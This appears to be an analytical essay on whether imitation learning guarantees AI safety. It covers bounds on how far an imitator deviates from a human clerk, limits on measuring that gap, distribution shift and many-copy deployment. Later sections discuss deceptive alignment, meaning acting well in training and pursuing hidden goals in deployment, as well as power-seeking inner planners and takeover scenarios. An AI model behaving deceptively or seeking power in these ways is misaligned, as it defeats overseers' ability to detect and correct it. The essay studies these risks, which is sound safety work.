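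4. B is an event of the trajectory, so the record of a run settles whether B happened.

It follows that

$$Q(B)\le q+d$$

If the clerk would make the payment in one quarter in a million and d is 0.0001, the assistant makes it in at most 101 quarters in a million. This follows from the event bound, which holds however the errors are arranged, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

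### Can anyone measure d?

The company can hold back some of the clerk's logged quarters and compute the assistant's average log-loss on them. Over whole runs, this average estimates KL(human‖imitator) plus the clerk's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the clerk is, but the company sees only the sum. Suppose the log-loss is 700 nats for a run of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. If the clerk's decisions are like independent tosses of a fair coin, the entropy is 693 nats and the KL is 7. If the clerk follows a fixed rule that the assistant has failed to learn, the entropy is zero and the KL is 700.

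To certify a small KL, the company would need a guaranteed lower bound on the clerk's entropy. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a large lower bound from samples alone, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. If a method is valid for every distribution with 99% confidence and is given a million runs, then about 98% of the time its lower bound will be at most 33 nats. In those cases, the company can't rule out a KL of 660 nats, even if the assistant copies a coin-tossing clerk perfectly. A million runs without a repeat would look the same whether the clerk had 10¹⁴ equally likely runs or vastly more.

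The theorem considers only whether runs match or differ, so assumptions about their structure can make the entropy easier to estimate. If the clerk's decisions depended only on the type of request, each type would recur thousands of times and the company could estimate the entropy well. The resulting guarantee would be only as reliable as that assumption. The company also can't get repeats by asking the clerk to go through the same history again, because the clerk would remember the first time.

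The company could also train a classifier to tell the clerk's records from the assistant's. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and errs with probability R, then TV is at least 1 − 2R, as *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) explains. An error rate of 45% shows that TV is at least 0.1, but the bound falls to zero at 50%. The paper suggests that two distributions are similar if no classifier yields a large lower bound, but the company can only try a few classifiers. Chance also limits what the company can detect. With 10,000 test records, the estimate of 1 − 2R has a standard error of about 0.01, a hundred times the d in the example.

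*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) shows that upper bounds on TV are very different from lower bounds. If a procedure's upper bounds are valid with 95% confidence for all distributions, then for continuous distributions it must return the useless bound of 1 at least 95% of the time, even if both samples come from the same distribution. Two finite samples from continuous distributions practically never share a value, so they are compatible with distributions that don't overlap at all.

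Typed text is discrete, so runs can repeat in principle, but there are enormously many possible runs. Hore and Barber cite results showing that telling identical distributions over K outcomes from ones a fixed distance apart takes on the order of K^(2/3) samples of each in the worst case. With five possible actions at each of 1,000 steps, there are about 10⁶⁹⁹ action sequences, so the test could need about 10⁴⁶⁶ runs. Real clerks are far more regular than the worst case, but a proof would have to assume that regularity.

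Hore and Barber propose measuring a blurred TV instead, which compares the two distributions after adding the same random noise to both. Their upper bounds on it hold for any distributions and any sample size, but can become uninformative when the data have many dimensions. The blurred TV never exceeds the TV, and it bounds only the events that are still recognisable after blurring. This may be enough for a robot's position, but it isn't for account numbers, since noise would mix up a supplier's account with its neighbours.

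Any test that only watches runs can miss rare deviations. McAllester and Stratos note that an outcome with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N samples, and about a 37% chance when N is large. An auditor who watches 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of never seeing a deviation that occurs once in a million runs. The auditor would need about three million runs without a deviation to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

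A company could ignore d and test for B directly, by simulating three million quarters and counting the payments to fraudsters. This is the better test for an event that someone has thought of and can recognise, because it doesn't penalise the assistant for harmless differences from the clerk. But the safety argument was attractive because it also covers events that nobody has listed.

If the model class contains the clerk's policy, Foster and colleagues' guarantee gives a value of d from the size of the class and the number of logged runs, without any measurement. Otherwise the misspecification floor remains, and nobody knows how high it is when the model imitates a person. The premise is therefore easiest to defend for routine work, where the clerk's every action is predictable and each deviation is visible.

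### What would the human do with more power?

For everyday harms, the company can estimate q from the clerk's past. Estimating q is harder for the harm Cohen and Hutter discuss, in which a system gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. They argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not do this, because no human has ever gained such control and very few humans who had it would accept extinction. They add that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, so any account of how it would go wrong needs unusually careful support.

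In a 2024 forum discussion of a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but called the argument for it weak. He objected that no human has ever controlled humanity because none has had the ability, so the lack of precedent doesn't show that none would have done it given the chance. We have no data on what people do with that much power. Barnett thinks imitators are probably safe because they won't have godlike abilities, but he considers weakness a poor basis for safety in the long run.

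The formal argument supports Barnett on this point, because P is the distribution that results when the human acts in the imitator's place, with the same access, speed and options. If a hundred billion people have lived and none has taken over the world, that suggests a person with ordinary powers has a probability below about three in a hundred billion of doing so in a lifetime. It doesn't suggest the same limit for someone who can read every email in a government or do a year's work overnight.

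A small d does not help much in such situations if they are rare. Let A be the event that a run offers an opportunity to seize power, and suppose that it has the same probability r under the human and the imitator. Applying the event bound to "A and B" and dividing by r gives

$$Q(B\mid A)\le P(B\mid A)+\frac{d}{r}$$

If d is 0.0001 and the opportunity arises in one run in 10,000, the second term is 1, so the bound does not rule out the imitator abusing every opportunity. The training log would also contain few examples of what the human did when the opportunity arose.

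Vasco Grilo, who had posted the preprint, replied that few people would want such power. He argued that someone who receives $10 million has little reason to take risks for $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would reproduce that reluctance. He added that people usually gain power slowly, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would not be behaving like a human. Barnett answered that this slowness also comes from limited ability. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, provided they could keep and spend it.

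Neither of them had measurements, but the disagreement matters less for extinction than for tyranny. If Barnett's guess is roughly right, q for "seizes enormous resources when able to" could be 10% or more, and a perfect imitator would be dangerous. But far fewer people want everyone dead than want to rule. Barnett was fairly confident that most people would not want to cause extinction, though he stressed that this extrapolates beyond all experience. His objection therefore weakens Cohen and Hutter's first reason more than their second.

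Geoffrey Miller also pointed out that some people want human extinction, or at least mass death, and that a system imitating them could share that aim. The value of q therefore depends on whom the system imitates. A company can choose which clerk its system imitates, but a model trained on the writing of millions of people has many demonstrators. If one in 10,000 of them would kill if given a certain opportunity, and each run imitates one of them at random, q is 0.0001 for runs with that opportunity. A user who opens the conversation with a militant's manifesto can raise q far above that, because the model then imitates the sort of person who would write one.

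### Deployment that differs from the log

Suppose that in deployment the environment changes, so that some sequences of requests and responses become more likely than before, given the same actions. Let C be the largest factor by which any of them does. The change multiplies P(τ) and Q(τ) by the same factor for each trajectory τ, so

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{deployment}}\le C\cdot\mathrm{TV}_{\text{log}}$$

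The inequality covers changes in starting situations as well as changes in responses later in the run. For example, an assistant that mishandles only the new invoice form, which appears in one in a thousand logged quarters, has a TV of 0.001. If every supplier adopts the form next year, C is 1,000 and the TV rises to 1. If a situation could never have occurred when the company made the log, C is infinite and the inequality gives no bound.

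Some environments change adversarially. A fraudster who learns that a machine runs the desk can send it thousands of test messages and keep the one that works. TV weights situations by how often they arise, but the fraudster looks for situations where the assistant differs most from the clerk. A company that expects such attacks needs a bound that holds for each situation separately, which is a much stronger requirement.

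Cohen and Hutter respond to a scenario from the essayist Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator of human text comes to treat its recent actions as part of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story by taking over the world. Branwen presented this as plausible enough to discuss, not as likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator would continue the story as a human author would. Human authors can describe a takeover in general terms, but they don't know a plan that would work, even if their keyboard were connected to the internet. This argument is convincing for plans that no human could write, but it doesn't extend to harms within an author's ability, such as a working phishing email, which a thriller writer could easily compose.

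Fairness, the condition that the environment respond to actions and not to who took them, is also hard to meet. Courts, for example, may hold the company to promises from the assistant that they would have excused from a tired employee. Cohen and colleagues remark that without fairness it is unclear what imitation accomplishes. Their definition also applies to the human, so if the clerk occasionally steps in, the clerk's decisions must not depend on who handled the earlier requests. A clerk who trusts the assistant too much, or resents it, breaks this condition. A partial remedy is to record the clerk working through the assistant's interface with customers who believe they are dealing with a machine, so that the log reflects the reactions the assistant will face.

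Runs may also last longer than those in the log. Most guarantees assume that the environment restarts, but Cohen and colleagues point out that a relationship with a client can't be restarted. The bound covers a single quarter that starts under the same conditions as the clerk's. It no longer applies if the assistant begins its second quarter with suppliers it annoyed in the first.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares how surprising a model finds its own text with how surprising it finds human text as the text grows longer. If the model's distribution over text matched the human one, the two averages would agree at every step. Cao and colleagues tested models from four families, with about 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopaedia articles, stories and programs of up to 1,024 tokens. The average surprise per token stayed flat or fell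 slightly over the course of human text but rose over the models' own text, a sign that errors were accumulating.

For articles and stories, larger models drifted almost as much as smaller ones. Cao and colleagues fit the drift to a power of the model's size and found an exponent of around −0.05. Even at −0.10, they calculate, cutting the drift by a factor of ten would take ten billion times as much data. For programs the exponent was about −0.3, so the same cut would take roughly 2,000 times as much. They attribute the slow improvement on text to its many rare words and ideas, which a model sees only once in training and which lead it into unfamiliar contexts when it produces them. These results don't give the size of the TV, but they show that it is not negligible for such models and that short test runs are a poor guide to long ones.

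Developers commonly counter the drift by cutting off the least likely tokens at each step, which improves the text but makes the imitation less faithful. Removing the bottom 5% of the probability and rescaling the rest moves the model's distribution at that step by a TV of 0.05. If the clerk reports a suspicious invoice to the police 1% of the time, the cut may remove that action. Cao and colleagues measured a similar effect from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They found that the largest tuned models had become too predictable.

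Reinforcement learning after the imitation phase changes the policy, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed that penalizing a policy for departing from a learned imitator is a weak substitute for keeping it close to the human. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation learners, which they want regulators to treat more leniently than systems that plan over the long term to get the best possible result. Most commercial chatbots started as imitators but no longer are, so this leniency would not automatically extend to them.

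Deployment could also differ from training because of deception. In the deceptive alignment argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from work by Hubinger and colleagues, a goal-directed component inside the network imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal in deployment. Cohen and Hutter object that the component would need to believe that its world continues after the next training update, and that nothing in the task of predicting humans requires that belief. They also argue that the component's only useful work during training would be to approve the output of the part of the network that computes what a human would do. A constant "yes" could do the same job, so training updates would tend to gradually remove the component.

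They admit that the second objection isn't decisive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the deciding and the imitating share parameters, the argument is weaker, though they think a more careful version still works. The company's log can't settle the matter, because such a component would behave well on exactly the kind of data the log contains.

### Harm that the record leaves out

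Some harms occur after the last recorded step. In a fair environment, q + d still bounds their probability, unless the assistant keeps working between that step and the harm. If it does, the allowance for extra risk grows every quarter. If d is 0.0001 per quarter, the allowance reaches about 4% over a century, even if the desk starts afresh each quarter.

Other harms fall outside the bound because the record is incomplete. Suppose the company logs the text of every reply but not the time it took. The clerk needs ten minutes for a difficult request, and the assistant needs a second. The texts may match perfectly while customers learn that they can send fifty variants of a claim in an hour. Adding the timing to the record would solve the problem in principle, but the TV between the clerk and the assistant would then be close to 1. The company could make the assistant wait, or it could use a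 different kind of argument to show that speed is harmless.

Replacing the clerk can itself do harm. After five years, perhaps nobody at the company remembers how to handle a disputed invoice, so nobody can check the assistant. This loss of knowledge doesn't happen within any single run, and a perfect copy of the clerk would cause it too.

A more exotic possibility is that the computation affects the world without going through the assistant's actions. Cohen and Hutter discuss this in reply to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about, so an imitator may contain a component that makes these choices in order to predict well. Controlling humanity makes most goals easier to reach, so the component may try to take control. Since it acts before the imitator produces any output, it might do so through a physical flaw in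 the hardware.

Cohen and Hutter grant that such flaws may exist. They reply that the component's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation, so the simplest account of their consequences includes nothing after the computation ends. A component that believes this account has no reason to look for a flaw. The reply is plausible, but it is an argument about what learning systems tend to believe. A bound on the imitator's actions doesn't support it, because the actions could match the human's until the damage was done.

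### A million copies

Suppose a company runs a million copies of the assistant for a quarter, and each has a TV of 0.0001 from the clerk. Under the best coupling, each copy's run is paired with a clerk's run, and the two differ with probability 0.0001. On average, at most 100 of the million runs then deviate, because expected values add whether or not the copies err independently.

The average leaves open how the deviations fall. Two cases are easy to compare if we suppose that the clerk never varies.

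| | Independent errors | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of deviating runs | 100 | 100 |
| Probability that no run deviates | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 99.99% |
| Probability that all million deviate | practically zero | 0.01% |
| TV for all the runs taken together | practically 1 | 0.0001 |

If errors are independent, about a hundred customers are affected each quarter, and the company apologises to them. If errors share a trigger, such as a faulty tax-table update that reaches every desk on the same morning, all the copies fail together in one quarter out of 10,000 and none fail in the others. The per-run bound allows both cases. It does limit the probability that at least half the copies deviate in the same quarter to 0.0002, since otherwise the average number of deviations per quarter would exceed 100. Whether that is low enough depends on whether half a million simultaneous failures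 would only inconvenience customers individually or would combine into a larger crisis, such as a bank run.

To rule out a collective disaster at a stricter level, the company needs a bound on the joint process, meaning the distribution over all million runs at once. The chain rule for TV provides one if the clerks hand over their desks one at a time. The joint TV is then at most 0.0001 if each copy contributes at most 10⁻¹⁰, given everything that happened at the other desks. The joint TV is also a clumsy measure here because, as the last row of the table shows, it is largest for the scattered errors that the company can most easily tolerate.

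Even perfect copies can fail together. Suppose the clerk panics at a rumour and pays every invoice early in one quarter in a thousand. Among a million clerks who panic independently, about a thousand would panic in any given quarter. A million exact copies that use the same sequence of random numbers would all panic at once, about every 250 years, even though each copy individually has a TV of zero. Separate random numbers prevent this, but a rumour that reaches every desk can still make all the copies panic. A million different people would have reacted in many different ways, and replacing them with copies of one clerk removes that variety, however good the copies are.

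All copies also come from the same training run. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a typical guarantee for behaviour cloning. With probability at least 1 − δ, KL(human‖imitator) over whole trajectories stays below a bound that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The probability is over the draw of the training data, which all copies share. If δ is 0.01 and the company runs a million copies, there is at most a 1% chance that the bound fails, but a failure would affect all million copies, rather than 10,000 of them, for as long as the model is in use.

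If the class contains the human, reducing this problem takes little extra data, because δ appears inside a logarithm in Foster and colleagues' guarantee. When ln|Π| is 10,000, lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion requires only about 0.2% more data. Under misspecification, however, the basic guarantee for log loss contains a factor of 1/δ, so a δ of one in a billion makes it worthless. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee also depends on a single event, that the true model never leaves the imitator's shortlist, and copies that share a shortlist all lose the true model if it does leave.

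The assumptions may be false, and that too would affect all the copies. If the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model class misses something important about the clerk, it can bound its overall probability of disaster only by q + d + 0.01, however small it makes q, d and δ.

### A planner inside the imitator

Measurement alone can't establish a small d, so the argument depends heavily on expectations about what training tends to produce. David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave a reason for pessimism in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People choose many of their actions by planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn to imitate them by planning too. But it won't learn the human process exactly, and it might plan toward the wrong goals, which could lead it to seek power as a means to them.

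In Krueger's example, the human plans over a limited period or cares only up to a point about any outcome, and the AI learns a version without the limit. If the human is a clerk who tries to keep complaints low this quarter, the AI would try to minimise complaints for all time, and might conclude that the surest way is to have no customers. This would be a case of mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

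Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all the data. If humans act like humans in most situations and happen to act optimally in a few, a model that switches between human and optimal planning is more complicated than one that describes humans throughout. This argument wouldn't apply to a log of only optimal actions, but nobody could assemble one, because people can't recognise which actions are optimal. And if acting optimally includes taking over the world to make sure of success, no human has ever done it. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is still easy to distinguish from someone who first seizes the world's resources to get the wording right.

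This reply works if the log contains enough decisions at which the limited and unlimited planners would act differently. Suppose it takes ten extra bits, or 6.9 nats, to describe the clerk's limited planning period, so the learner initially favours the unlimited planner by that much. Suppose also that the clerk's actual choice at one of these decisions has a probability of 50% under the limited planner and 1% under the unlimited one. That decision shifts the learner towards the limited planner by ln 50, or 3.9 nats, so two such decisions reverse the preference. A long log should contain thousands of them, because clerks go home at five, skip tedious checks and miss chances to make money every day.

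The reply is weaker where the log has no such decisions. Barnett's objection applies again there, because the records are the same whether the clerk would not seize power or could not. Ordinary laziness is evidence against a tireless planner, but a learner could explain it by modelling the clerk as a planner who is lazy about small matters and ruthless when the stakes are high enough. Cohen and Hutter would object that this is again a cumbersome model with a special case, and they may well be right, but one could not tell from the log.

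Yudkowsky has made the related argument that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planning routine, which will find that controlling humans serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a routine can compute a plan without carrying it out. An imitator of someone who plans to manufacture computers may work out which emails that person would send, but the emails are not sent unless the rest of the program outputs them as actions. The routine would try to influence the real world through the computer's memory only if it were given that task, and imitating people gives no reason to assign it.

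A trajectory bound would avoid much of this dispute because it applies whatever goes on inside the imitator. If d is 0.0001 in deployment, even a planner with harmful goals causes B with a probability of at most q + 0.0001 per run, and it would have to behave like the clerk almost all the time. The bound would not rule out a dangerous planner that acts only in very rare runs, waits until after the horizon, or meets an opportunity in deployment that the bound's setting did not include.

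Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is and listed three considerations, which correspond closely to questions about d. First, the approximation may be good enough that the mistakes are harmless, in which case d is small for the events that matter. Second, the human may know things the model doesn't, which would make the model's solution look very different and raise the misspecification floor. Third, designers could restrict the model class to exclude solutions that involve planning. That would remove the dangerous planners, but it could also raise the floor, because the restricted class couldn't represent a human who plans.
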